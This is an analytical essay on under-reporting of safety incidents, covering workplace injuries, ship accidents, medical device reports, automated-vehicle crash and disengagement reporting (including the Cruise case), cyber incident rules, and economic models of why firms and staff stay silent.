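In Britain, regulations known as RIDDOR require employers to report deaths, certain listed injuries such as most fractures, and any other injury that keeps a worker from their normal work for more than seven days. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces much of RIDDOR, uses a household survey to estimate how many injuries go unreported. For 2024/25, HSE counted 59,219 reports of non-fatal injuries to employees, while the survey suggested that about 124,000 workers had injuries that kept them off work for more than seven days.

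Dividing the number of reports by the survey estimate gives 48%, but the two do not cover quite the same injuries. The reports include fractures that led to a shorter absence, and the survey includes self-employed people. HSE's *Data Sources* (2025) puts the reporting rate at around half of reportable non-fatal injuries to employees, and says that the authorities hear of almost all deaths. The survey's response rates have fallen, and its estimates have become less precise.

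Researchers from the Royal Liverpool University Hospital interviewed 581 injured workers for HSE and found that employers had reported only 30% of the injuries, according to EHS Today's *U.K.: Research Points to Injury Underreporting* (2007). HSE's own estimate at the time was 50%. The duty to report then began at three days' absence instead of seven, and one hospital's patients may not represent the country. Still, a difference of 20 percentage points under the same law is a reason to treat "around half" as a rough figure.

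HSE is also concerned about reports that employers did not need to make. In April 2026 it opened a consultation on RIDDOR, which included plans to simplify the online form to reduce both under-reporting and over-reporting. If some of the 59,219 reports describe injuries that did not have to be reported, the share of reportable injuries that were reported is lower than the simple ratio.

### Ship accidents

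Maritime authorities keep registers of accidents to ships that fly their country's flag, and commercial firms compile worldwide registers for insurers and analysts. Hassel (2010), in *Underreporting of maritime accidents to vessel accident databases* (turned into a journal article by Hassel, Asbjornslett and Hole in 2011), matched one commercial register, IHS Fairplay, with the records of eight flag states. The study covers accidents between 2005 and 2009 to commercial ships of at least 100 gross tonnes. To make the records comparable, Hassel kept only six types of accident, including collisions, fires and groundings, and removed injuries to crew, pollution and near misses.

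Norway's authority had 596 accidents on file and the commercial register had 529, with 203 in both. The formula gives a total of about 1,553 accidents, of which the authority had recorded 38%. The summary of the thesis says that 41% of accidents to Norwegian ships went unreported, but that figure covers only accidents missing from both registers. The authority itself lacked 62%. On the same calculation, the British authority had recorded 57% and the Canadian one 75%. Hassel trusted the data from these three countries most. Among the other countries, for example, Greece had lost some of its records, and the US Coast Guard's data contained only collisions and groundings.

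The two registers were probably not independent. Both could learn of an accident from the press, and officials sometimes exchanged information with the commercial firm, which treated its sources as a trade secret. Hassel therefore also used an estimator by the statistician Anne Chao that is less sensitive to such links. If a accidents appear only in the authority's register, b only in the commercial one and m in both, the two methods estimate the number in neither register as follows:

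standard formula: a × b / m

Chao's estimator: (a + b)² / 4m

The two formulas give the same figure when a and b are equal, and Chao's gives a higher one when a and b are far apart. For British ships, a was 1,199, b was 172 and m was 229, so the standard formula gives about 900 unknown accidents and Chao's gives about 2,050. The British authority's capture rate is therefore 57% with the standard formula and 39% with Chao's. It would be 89% if there were no unknown accidents. For Norway, where a and b were close, the two formulas give almost the same result.

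Hassel discarded records without a ship's identification number or other vital details, so an accident reported without them could count as unreported. This makes the authorities look worse than they were. An earlier study of Norwegian tankers, summarised by Sormunen, Hänninen and Kujala, found that the Norwegian authority captured at most 41% of accidents. That is close to Hassel's 38%, but the study offers limited confirmation because it compared the same two registers.

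### Late reports about medical devices

A report can also arrive too late to be much use. US manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that one of their devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes an analysis of 4.4 million such reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% of them on time, 4.5% between one and six months after learning of the event, and 9.1% later than that. The late reports included 1,004 deaths.

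About 600,000 reports are known to have missed the deadline, or 16% of those with usable dates. The article's opening figure of more than 1.2 million also includes some 685,000 reports with missing or invalid dates, which could have been on time. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. Reports were late more often for high-risk devices (22.4%) than for low-risk ones (6.9%).

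These figures are not comparable to the hospital or shipping figures because they cover only reports that the FDA eventually received.

### Comparing like with like

The other studies use different denominators, but most can be compared by the share of independently identified events that the responsible organisation had also reported.

| Who had to report, and what | Independent source | Events found | Share also reported | Source |
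|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hospitals, serious harm to state systems (2012 study) | Review of patient records | 35 | 9% | HHS OIG |
| Michigan employers, amputations, 2016–18 | Hospital reports | 1,153 | 31% | Reilly and colleagues |
| Norwegian ships, accidents, 2005–09 | Commercial register | 529 | 38% | Hassel |
| British ships, accidents, 2005–09 | Commercial register | 401 | 57% | Hassel |
| US nursing homes, serious falls, 2022–23 | Hospital bills | about 42,000 | 57% | HHS OIG |
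| Canadian ships, accidents, 2005–09 | Commercial register | 608 | 75% | Hassel |

The hospital figure is the lowest and the least certain, since it comes from only three reports. It may be low partly because record review finds events that staff never recognised as harm, whereas hospital bills and commercial registers contain only events that somebody had already noticed. The other rows therefore probably overstate the capture rate, for the same reason that overlapping registers do.

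In some industries, but not all, more severe incidents are more likely to be reported. British authorities hear of almost all deaths at work but only about half of the lesser injuries, and Hassel cites research showing that milder injuries from road accidents were more often under-reported. In the US hospitals, severe events were no more likely than temporary harm to enter the hospital's own system. This is probably because a death in a warehouse is obviously an accident, while a death on a ward can look like the result of the patient's illness.

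These methods reveal little about near misses. The hospital bills and surveillance records exist because somebody was hurt, and Hassel removed near misses before matching the registers. RIDDOR requires reports of certain "dangerous occurrences" even when nobody is injured, but the household survey covers only injuries and illness, so it gives no total to compare those reports with.

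## How reporting thresholds leave events out

Many of the hospitals that failed to record patient harm had defined harm narrowly. A legislature can cause the same omissions across a whole industry by wording its reporting threshold narrowly. The wording also determines who must decide whether an event is reportable, sometimes within a day of it happening, and how much they need to know to decide.

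Most reporting thresholds use one or more of four triggers: actual harm, an observable event on a list, a judgment about how serious the risk is, and an intervention, where a person had to take over from an automated system.

### Harm that has occurred

Reporting thresholds based on harm are the easiest to apply, because the organisation only needs to know how much harm occurred. Under Britain's seven-day rule, for example, a payroll clerk can tell from the eighth day whether an injury has kept someone off work long enough to be reportable, using attendance records that don't include near misses.

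A law that requires reports only when the harm is large will miss even more. In 2016 the EU adopted the NIS Directive, its first general cybersecurity law. Operators of essential services such as power, water and hospitals had to report incidents that significantly disrupted their service. They had to consider how many users were affected, for how long and over how wide an area. In 2018 the European Commission set numerical thresholds for online marketplaces, search engines and cloud providers. One was an outage of more than 5 million user-hours in the EU. If a cloud service with a million users there failed for four hours, or 4 million user-hours, the provider would have to report the outage only if it met another criterion, such as causing a single user to lose more than €1 million.

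Operators filed few reports under these thresholds. Serious attacks may also have been rare, or operators may have ignored the law, but the wording alone excluded many incidents. An intruder could spend months inside a power company's network, learning how to shut it down, and the company would not have to report it as long as the power supply continued. Britain had written the directive into national law, and in November 2025 its government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to close this gap. The bill would extend the reporting duty to incidents that could have a significant impact.

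### Listed events

A law can list specific dangerous events that must be reported, so that no one has to judge what might have happened in a near miss. The "dangerous occurrences" in Britain's RIDDOR regulations include the collapse of a substantial part of a scaffold more than five metres high, the failure of a load-bearing part of lifting equipment, and machinery touching an overhead power line. A site manager who sees a crane's boom give way can tell that a report is due without knowing the cause. An inspector who later finds the broken boom can also show that the employer should have reported it.

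Some entries on the list still require judgment, such as whether an escaped substance could injure someone. The bigger weakness is that the list covers only what its writers have thought of. It doesn't include the skid on the oil, or any new kind of failure until somebody adds it. Fixed limits also leave out events that fall just below them, so a scaffold collapse may not count if the scaffold is four and a half metres high.

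### The Standing General Order on automated driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, uses both listed events and harm to define what must be reported. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which steer, brake and accelerate but require a human to watch the road throughout.

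The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. It applies if the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Companies must report within five days if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag went off. The same deadline applies if any vehicle had to be towed away, but only for crashes involving an automated driving system. Companies report less serious crashes of these systems monthly.

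The duty to report begins when the company has "notice" of the crash. An unverified news story or customer complaint can count as notice, so the company can't delay the report by investigating first. But it has no duty to report a crash it never hears about. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, note that companies differ in their access to crash information. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit data after an impact may report crashes that a competitor would never learn about, and so appear less safe.

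The order counts an event as a crash only if there is a physical impact and at least alleged damage or injury. If a driverless car runs a red light and narrowly misses a cyclist, the incident therefore doesn't have to be reported. If a car using Level 2 assistance hits a parked lorry and has to be towed away, that crash isn't reportable either, provided that nobody went to hospital and no airbag went off. The order also leaves out a crash in which another driver runs into the back of a driverless car and causes less than $1,000 of damage, even though the driverless car may have braked for no reason.

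The 2025 amendment also replaced a one-day deadline with the five-day one, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). NHTSA presented the changes as a way to cut unnecessary burdens while keeping the safety benefits. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the amendment dropped some reports and did little about companies that under-report. The delay seems to do little harm to crash statistics, since a fuller report on day five may be more useful than a sketchy one on day one. It matters more if a software fault could cause a similar crash that week.

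NHTSA's crash reporting order doesn't require companies to say how far their vehicles drove, so the reports can't show which company's cars crash more often per mile. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) filled this gap for San Francisco with mileage that companies had reported to California regulators, but still had too little data to tell whether automated cars were safer than human drivers. In 2025 NHTSA planned to turn the order into a permanent rule that might cover more incidents and require companies to report mileage, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*.

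### What Cruise left out

An event can meet the threshold and still reach the authority in a misleading form. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran her over and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

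The order clearly required a report, and Cruise filed one the next day. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that the report described the collision but left out the dragging, as did a second report on 11 October. Cruise first included the dragging, the part of the event that revealed most about the software, in an update on 3 November. Without it, the written account described only a collision that a hit-and-run driver had caused and that the Cruise car had braked for but could not avoid.

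NHTSA had a video of the crash that contradicted Cruise's written report, which is rare for a regulator that depends on companies' own accounts. Cruise employees tried to play the video in a call with the agency the morning after the crash, but the section showing the dragging failed to play, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy later that day, before it submitted the written report.

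Cruise paid a $1.5 million civil penalty in its September 2024 settlement with NHTSA. That November it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. After a review of its earlier reports, it added details to four other reports, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The settlement also required Cruise to report its mileage by postcode, its software updates and the traffic violations it knew about, ticketed or not. NHTSA thus obtained much of the context that its general order lacks, but from one company and after a scandal.

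### Judgments about risk

Lawmakers who want to learn about dangers before they cause harm often require organisations to report "serious" or "significant" incidents. The organisation then has to estimate consequences that may not be clear for weeks.

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA, will largely work this way. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the proposed rule covers only incidents that "actually jeopardize" an information system or the data on it, which excludes failed attacks. An incident must also meet one of four criteria: a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability; a serious effect on safety and resilience; significant operational disruption; or a significant compromise through a third party. Companies must report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that such an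 incident occurred.

Suppose a utility's security team finds an unknown account on a billing server and doesn't know whether the intruder copied anything or reached other machines. If the team decides the intrusion is probably minor, the 72-hour reporting period never starts. A company that investigates slowly also has longer before it must report. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team that has just removed an intruder has good reason to feel that its defences worked.

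Vague wording can also produce too many reports, because cautious lawyers will advise their clients to file when in doubt. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) estimated that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. If each filed one doubtful report a year, CISA would receive more than 860 a day. At public meetings in June 2026, several participants warned that the definition would flood the agency with low-value information, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026). CISA repeatedly asked speakers to suggest objective criteria but did not commit to changing the definition.

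CIRCIA also requires a covered organisation to report a ransom payment within 24 hours, even if the attack would not otherwise qualify. This trigger is much clearer because whoever pays a ransom knows when they paid and how much. But a victim that refuses to pay and restores its files from backups has no payment to report, so CISA will hear of the attack only if the victim considers it substantial.

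None of these duties applies yet. CISA missed its September 2026 target for publishing the final rule and sent it for White House review on 1 October (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). The rule was still under review on 11 November (MeriTalk, *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House*, 2026). National Law Review expects it to take effect in early 2027.

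In 2022 the EU replaced its first directive with NIS2, which relies more on judgment. Organisations must now report an incident that has caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. The intruder in the power company's network would probably count. NIS2 also defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but was prevented or did not materialise. Organisations may report near misses but don't have to, so the duty leaves out an attack that the defences stop at the last moment, even though it can cover one that gets in and does no damage.

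The Commission added numerical thresholds for some digital companies in 2024 to reduce the guesswork. A cloud provider, for instance, must report if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. The four-hour outage that fell short of 5 million user-hours would now have to be reported.

### California's count of disengagements

California came close to requiring reports of near misses when it began to regulate self-driving cars. From 2014, companies that tested them on public roads had to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) an annual report listing every "disengagement". The Robot Report quotes the definition, which covers cases where the car detects a failure of its technology and cases where safe operation requires the test driver to take control immediately. If a driver grabs the wheel just before the car would have hit a cyclist, the event is both a disengagement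 and a near miss.

Some disengagements were clearly near misses. Song and colleagues, as summarised by Chen and Shladover, found that 68% of the disengagements in their study happened when a collision would otherwise have been imminent. But they examined sequences of events that led up to crashes, so the share among routine disengagements is probably much lower.

After a test driver makes a quick decision to take over, the company decides whether safety required it. That depends on what the car would have done if the driver had waited, which nobody observed. Companies made this judgment differently. Some chose not to report manual disengagements that they considered unnecessary, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). A company could also reduce its count by making the software hand control back to the driver less readily, which would not necessarily make the car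 any safer.

Apple's reports on its self-driving car tests show how much the definition mattered. In a letter to the DMV, Apple called its reports up to June 2018 "over-inclusive" (AppleInsider, *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV*). From July it disclosed only "Important Disengagements", which might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. Its cars had one disengagement every 1.1 miles on the full count and one every 2,005 miles under the new threshold, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019). The software may also have improved, but most of the difference, a factor of about 1,800, must come from the change in definition.

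For the same year, Waymo (2019) announced one disengagement per 11,017 miles. Its cars looked either 10,000 times or five and a half times as reliable as Apple's, depending on the Apple figure used. Even the smaller ratio is a fair comparison only if both companies used the same threshold and drove on similar roads. Lin and colleagues point out that a disengagement rate depends on the company's choice of vehicles, routes and testing strategy as well as on how its software behaves.

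California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) states that the reports are not designed for comparing companies, and that they leave out simulations, private roads and tests in other states. They also leave out commercial services. Chen and Shladover write that once a company moved from testing to deployment, it had to report only crashes to the DMV and stopped reporting disengagements and mileage. The disengagement count therefore ended when the cars began to carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel to intervene.

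California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight* (2026). The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. That description is broader than the rule's own definition, so the regulator seems to have been no more consistent than the companies.

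Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably. The industry had asked for this change, which should remove many uninformative reports. But the company still has to diagnose the cause of each takeover. If every component works as designed but the software misjudges what a cyclist will do, the company could argue that there was no malfunction. The old definition would have covered that case if the driver had to take over to avoid a collision.

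Some of the new information doesn't depend on the company's diagnosis. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech. The department's proposal also required companies to report their mileage during deployment as well as testing, which would let the department calculate rates per mile.

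### Choosing between late reports and too many

A threshold based on harm is clear, but the authority doesn't hear about a danger until it has hurt someone. A broader threshold can bring earlier warning, but its wording is vague and it produces many reports. Whether the extra reports help depends on how well the authority can sort them.

In an invented example, an industry has 10,000 incidents a year, of which 20 are warnings of a disaster. A harm threshold produces 100 reports, including 4 of the warnings, while a broad threshold produces 5,000 reports, including 16. The authority has enough staff to investigate 1,000 reports. Under the harm threshold, it investigates every report and finds all 4 warnings. Under the broad threshold, it receives 50 times as many reports, but if it picks which ones to investigate at random, it can expect to find only about 3 warnings (16 × 1,000 / 5,000).

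Now suppose that a quick first screening discards 4,000 of the 5,000 reports and loses only a quarter of the warnings. The staff then find 12 warnings. The US nuclear regulator screens reports this way with the help of its plant models, but a new industry may have no comparable way to tell warnings from unimportant reports.

When machines record their own behaviour, a law can capture some of the events that reporting thresholds leave out by defining a near miss with a measurement. California's proposal required companies to report hard braking during tests, defined as a loss of at least 3 metres per second of speed (about 7 mph), with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. A computer can apply that definition to every mile driven, and the result doesn't depend on whether an engineer thinks the braking was necessary.

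The measure counts only events in which the car brakes. A car that never detects a pedestrian and passes within inches of them would not be counted, although that may be the more alarming failure. Companies could also tune their software to brake just below the reporting threshold. And the measure applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. According to Chen and Shladover, most of San Francisco's road network consists of local roads with limits of 25 mph or less. Many close calls with pedestrians on those roads would go unreported, however hard the car braked.

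## Why people and organisations stay silent

An event can clearly meet a reporting threshold and still go unreported because nobody chooses to file, as probably happened with many of the amputations in Michigan. Silence makes sense for an employer weighing the consequences, because reporting is certain to have a downside, while silence has one only if the authority finds out.

### A model of the decision to report

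Suppose a firm cares only about money and knows that an incident is reportable. It will report if:

c + L < p × F

Here c is the cost of preparing the report, L is the extra liability and sanctions the firm expects if it reports, p is the chance that the authority would learn of the event without the report, and F is the penalty for hiding it. L excludes costs the firm would face either way, such as a claim from an injured worker who is already suing.

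In an invented example, a crane at a port drops a container where nobody is standing. The firm expects reporting the accident to cost $20,500, made up of $500 in staff time to prepare the report and $20,000 in fines, higher insurance premiums and lost business. The crew has cleared away the debris, so the authority has only a 2% chance of hearing about the accident from anyone else. The penalty for hiding it is $100,000, so staying silent has an expected cost of $2,000 (0.02 × 100,000), and the firm decides not to report.

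The legislature would have to raise the penalty above $1,025,000 (20,500 / 0.02) to change that decision without changing anything else. A fine that large could bankrupt a small firm. A court might refuse to impose it when nobody was hurt, and firms that expect the court to refuse have little reason to fear the fine.

If the container had crushed someone's leg, there would be an ambulance record, a hospital file and probably a claim for compensation. If this evidence raised p to 50%, silence would cost $50,000, and the firm would report unless the injury also added more than $29,500 to the cost of reporting. A near miss often leaves no such evidence, so a law that requires firms to report near misses depends on a penalty they have little reason to fear.

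Near misses have the advantage of leaving no victim to sue. If the chance of discovery is 2%, the firm will report when doing so costs less than $2,000 in total. If the authority and the firm's insurer agreed not to penalise it for reported near misses, and this cut L to $1,000, reporting would cost $1,500 and the firm would report even if the fine stayed the same. Immunity for pilots and the safe harbours proposed for AI companies both work by reducing L.

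Giving other people a way to report can also change the decision. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency room in which staff reports did most to identify new incidents, but reports from patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers also helped. Suppose a lorry driver saw the container fall and has an independent 20% chance of telling the authority. Then p rises to 21.6% (1 − 0.98 × 0.80), and the expected cost of silence rises to $21,600, slightly more than the cost of reporting. Without the witness, the fine would have to be more than ten times as high to have the same effect.

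### Self-reporting and audits in theory

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied the same decision for offences in general by adding self-reporting to a model in which the authority catches only some offenders. The authority charges people who report themselves slightly less than the penalty they could expect, on average, if they kept quiet. They then gain by reporting, but they still pay almost as much on average as before, so they have nearly the same reason to avoid causing harm. Kaplow and Shavell consider self-reporting beneficial because the authority doesn't have to spend money on detecting people who have already reported, and because those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

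The discount has to be very large when discovery is unlikely. In the crane example, the total cost of reporting would have to fall from $20,500 to less than $2,000. The authority can waive its own fines, but it can't stop customers and insurers from reacting to the incident. If $15,000 of the firm's expected loss is lost business and higher premiums, reporting would still cost $15,500 even if the authority waived every fine, and the firm would stay silent.

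The alternative is to make discovery more likely. Prompted by the proposed EU NIS Directive, Laube and Böhme (2015) examined whether audits could do this for cybersecurity in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*. In their model, two identical firms decide how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches they detect. A breach at one firm can spread to the other, and the authority uses reports to help firms protect themselves. The regulator audits firms at random. An audit always finds any breach, and a firm that hasn't reported it pays a sanction on top of the disclosure costs it had tried to avoid.

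Under these assumptions, a firm reports only if the probability of an audit is at least:

a = q / (q + S)

where q is the cost of disclosing a breach and S is the sanction. This is the same comparison as in the crane example, except that a firm caught hiding something also pays the cost of disclosure. With the crane firm's figures, the threshold is about 17% (20,500 / 120,500).

In Laube and Böhme's model, no sanction, however large, will make a firm report if disclosure has any cost and there are no audits. If the sanction equals the cost of disclosure, the regulator has to audit half of all firms. Germany had 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so Laube and Böhme calculate that it would need more than 40,000 audits. A sanction ten times the cost of disclosure would reduce the number to about 7,300 (80,000 / 11).

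But high sanctions also hurt honest firms, because an audit can't distinguish a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. In their illustrations, Laube and Böhme assume that firms' detection tools miss 20% of breaches. If the regulator audits half of all firms, 10% of those with a breach (0.2 × 0.5) will pay a sanction for a breach they didn't know about.

The assumption that audits find everything is optimistic even for computer systems, which often keep logs. It's much less realistic for a near miss in which a container hit nobody. If an audit had a 4% chance of uncovering that near miss, auditing half of all firms would give a p of only 2%, the figure at which the crane firm stayed silent.

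Even when audits make firms report, society may not benefit. In Laube and Böhme's model, mandatory reporting reduces total costs only if breaches spread easily between firms, disclosure is cheap, firms detect most breaches, and the authority is good at turning reports into useful advice. They write that no empirical evidence supports the optimistic assumptions about authorities that such laws require. Their model also omits what the regulator spends on audits, which makes enforcement look better than it would be in practice.

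A reporting duty may also change how hard firms look for problems. In a companion model from Laube and Böhme's *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), firms with such a duty spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. Depending on how the regulator enforces the duty, they may instead shift their priorities from detection to prevention. If a law penalises only firms that knew about an event, a firm can protect itself by not finding out. The US crash reporting order carries this risk because carmakers don't have to report crashes they don't know about.

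### The reasons staff give

These models treat a firm as a single person who knows what happened. But usually an employee, such as a nurse or a track worker, has to speak up first, and a fine for hiding the event would normally fall on the employer. Most research on why staff don't speak up has been done in hospitals, by asking the staff themselves.

Fear is the most common explanation in this research. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, a 2017 review of 110 articles, counted 748 mentions of barriers to reporting. Fear of adverse consequences accounted for 161 of them (22%), the reporting process for 110 (15%) and the characteristics of the incident for 92 (12%). Blame or the judgement of others came up 46 times, and lawsuits only 30. These counts reflect what researchers wrote about, which may differ from what prevents the most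 reports.

Individual surveys also suggest that much of the fear is about consequences at work. In *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses*, 183 of 308 nurses (59%) said they worried about disciplinary action. In *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, a small survey of surgeons and trainees, 26 of 39 respondents (67%) agreed that a report feels as if it is about the person and not the problem.

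*Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence because it covers events as well as attitudes. The study surveyed 872 nurses at a Chinese hospital for infectious diseases. In the previous 12 months, 392 of them had come into contact with patients' blood or body fluids, for example through a needle injury. They recalled 747 such exposures and had not reported 373 (50%). Of the 232 nurses who had left at least one exposure unreported, 45% said they feared blame, 42% worried about their appraisal or contract, 38% were put off by the length of the process, and 22% thought the risk was negligible.

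Nurses without a permanent contract were 30% more likely to have left an exposure unreported, after adjusting for factors such as age, rank and clinical area. The model would predict this because they have more to lose, but a survey at one point in time can't show that insecure jobs caused the silence. Some under-reporting was linked to lack of knowledge rather than fear, as nurses who knew little or nothing about the procedure were 56% more likely to under-report.

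These nurses also had a personal reason to report, because a report could lead to blood tests and preventive treatment. Some seem to have taken this into account. Among nurses whose latest exposure involved a patient known to carry HIV or hepatitis B or C, 46% had left an exposure unreported during the year, compared with 65% of those whose latest patient was known not to be infected. The comparison is rough, because the unreported exposure wasn't necessarily the latest one. Still, many nurses gave up a possible medical benefit by not reporting, so the drawbacks of reporting must have seemed large to them or the danger small.

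People also stay silent for more mundane reasons: reporting takes effort and can seem pointless. In an Australian survey included in *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, more than half of the doctors and over 40% of the nurses thought that the form took too long or that the incident was too trivial. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, hospital staff said that long, complex forms (30%) and a lack of feedback (31%) discouraged them from reporting.

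Staff who get little feedback may still believe that someone acts on their reports. About two-thirds of the surgeons and trainees said they heard too little about changes made in response to reports, but 28 of the 39 believed that their supervisors took action. The hospital could make reporting seem more worthwhile to these staff simply by telling them what it had done.

Other staff don't think a report is needed. In a survey of 229 Jordanian nurses, summarised in *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, 52% thought a medication error had to be "serious" to warrant a report. A nurse who believes this will leave nearly every near miss unreported without feeling any conflict. Similarly, 149 of the 308 nurses (48%) in the survey about discipline felt that discussing the case with the person involved was enough.

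*Evaluating incident learning systems and safety culture in two radiation oncology departments* found little deliberate silence. Of 94 staff, 48 had reported an incident in the previous six months. Of the 46 who hadn't, 34 said they hadn't noticed any incident, five had told a team leader who then filed the report, and only one had chosen not to report. People may be reluctant to admit such a choice, but if most of these answers are true, heavier penalties for not reporting would have produced almost no extra reports in those departments.

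The surveys support the left-hand side of the model, since staff say that effort and personal consequences put them off reporting. They don't test the right-hand side. None of the reasons above is that staff expected to get away with not reporting, but they are unlikely to say so in a questionnaire about barriers.

### Injury targets at Network Rail

A case from Britain's railways shows what can happen when managers change the consequences of reporting. Network Rail, which runs most of the country's rail infrastructure, took track maintenance in-house in 2004 and began to use numerical targets and league tables to improve performance, including safety. In April 2010 the rail regulator noticed that the company and its contractors were reporting oddly few "lost-time" injuries, only about one for every major injury such as a broken bone. A lost-time injury was then one that left someone unable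 to do their normal work for more than three days.

The *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011), by the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, found that the ratio had been about three to one in 2005. Over the same five years, the number of minor injuries per major injury, counting only minor injuries that didn't have to be reported, rose from about 14 to 18. Workers were therefore still recording small injuries and the most serious ones, while those in between seemed to be disappearing from the records.

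RSSB estimated that 500 to 600 lost-time injuries had gone unreported in the two divisions responsible for maintenance and infrastructure projects, or 37–42% of the total. The estimate assumed that there should have been 2.7 to 3 lost-time injuries for each major injury. That ratio may be too high, because in construction, for example, it was about two to one. Using the construction ratio would reduce the shortfall but not eliminate it, as the ratio in these two divisions had fallen to 1.1 by 2009/10.

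Network Rail searched its own records and could identify only 76 additional lost-time injuries, partly because the records lacked detail and too much time had passed to ask the people involved. In the same search, it found that 14% of major injuries were missing from its internal safety reports, mostly because staff had misclassified them. A broken leg is harder to hide than a bad back, so the contrast fits the model, although the two percentages come from different methods.

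Several of the company's safety initiatives had made a reportable injury count against local managers. From 2006, teams received certificates for long periods without a reportable injury, and notice boards listed how many days each section manager's team had gone without one. A league table ranked 40 maintenance units, and their managers said that head office praised those at the top and reprimanded the bottom ten. A unit lost points for a reportable injury and could also lose the points for a certificate.

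After such an injury, the section manager had to travel to London to see the director of maintenance. These meetings were apparently group discussions about safety in general, but section managers expected a reprimand, and the journey alone was enough to stop some of them from reporting. Staff also noticed that, after an accident, some senior managers no longer began by asking "How's the guy?" and instead asked how long he was likely to have off.

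Frontline workers told RSSB that the targets and league table wouldn't stop them from reporting an injury. But supervisors passed the pressure on to them. Callers to a confidential phone line described section managers who gave less overtime or worse shifts to people who reported accidents. Repeated reorganisations had made workers afraid that reporting would mark them out for redundancy.

Many workers also believed that time off after an accident counted towards the company's absence procedure, which could end in dismissal. Managers could choose not to count it and said they did so, but the workers' belief was enough to discourage reports. It was often easy to stay silent, because an injured worker could struggle on with help from colleagues, or say nothing if the next few days were already days off.

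Some under-reporting was accidental. For example, some managers didn't know that days on lighter work counted towards the three-day limit. But RSSB concluded that most of the omissions were deliberate. After Network Rail explained the rules again in 2010, it classed 10.2% of recorded minor injuries as reportable, up from 3.8% in the same part of the previous year. The rise could mean that managers had misunderstood the rules, or that they realised the regulator was now checking.

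RSSB found no evidence that directors had hidden injuries to protect their bonuses. The injury rate didn't directly affect those bonuses, and directors believed it was falling because of better equipment and working practices. When they introduced the certificates and league tables, nobody had considered how these might affect reporting, so the workforce learned to stay silent without any instruction from directors.

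The review relied on 81 interviews and 36 usable contacts through the confidential line, which RSSB did not treat as a statistical sample. People with a grievance were probably more likely to call. But some line managers had deliberately withheld the leaflet advertising the line, so others with something to say may never have heard of it.

### Why firms stay silent

A worker may stay silent to protect their job or a colleague. A firm has other reasons, mainly legal liability, reputation, contracts and the behaviour of its rivals.

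The strongest pressure on Network Rail's contractors not to report injuries came from their contracts. Network Rail considered injury rates when it assessed contractors for work, and in 2006 it had suspended Carillion, one of the largest, from bidding because of poor safety performance. Contractors widely believed that a high reported injury rate had led to the suspension, and some thought Carillion had suffered partly for reporting honestly. For track renewal firms, the injury rate made up only 6% of the scorecard that determined how they shared a bonus, but a small difference in score could change a firm's rank and cost it perhaps £100,000 in a good year. Many contractors had so few injuries that one more report could push them over their target.

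Some contractors responded by hiding injuries. According to RSSB, certain companies had an unwritten policy of not reporting, and some workers were paid to return on light duties so that no lost-time injury would be recorded. Other companies reassigned working hours between projects to make the injury rate look lower. Workers without guaranteed hours may have done as much as 80% of contractors' work, which made it harder to find out whether an injured person had recovered after three days.

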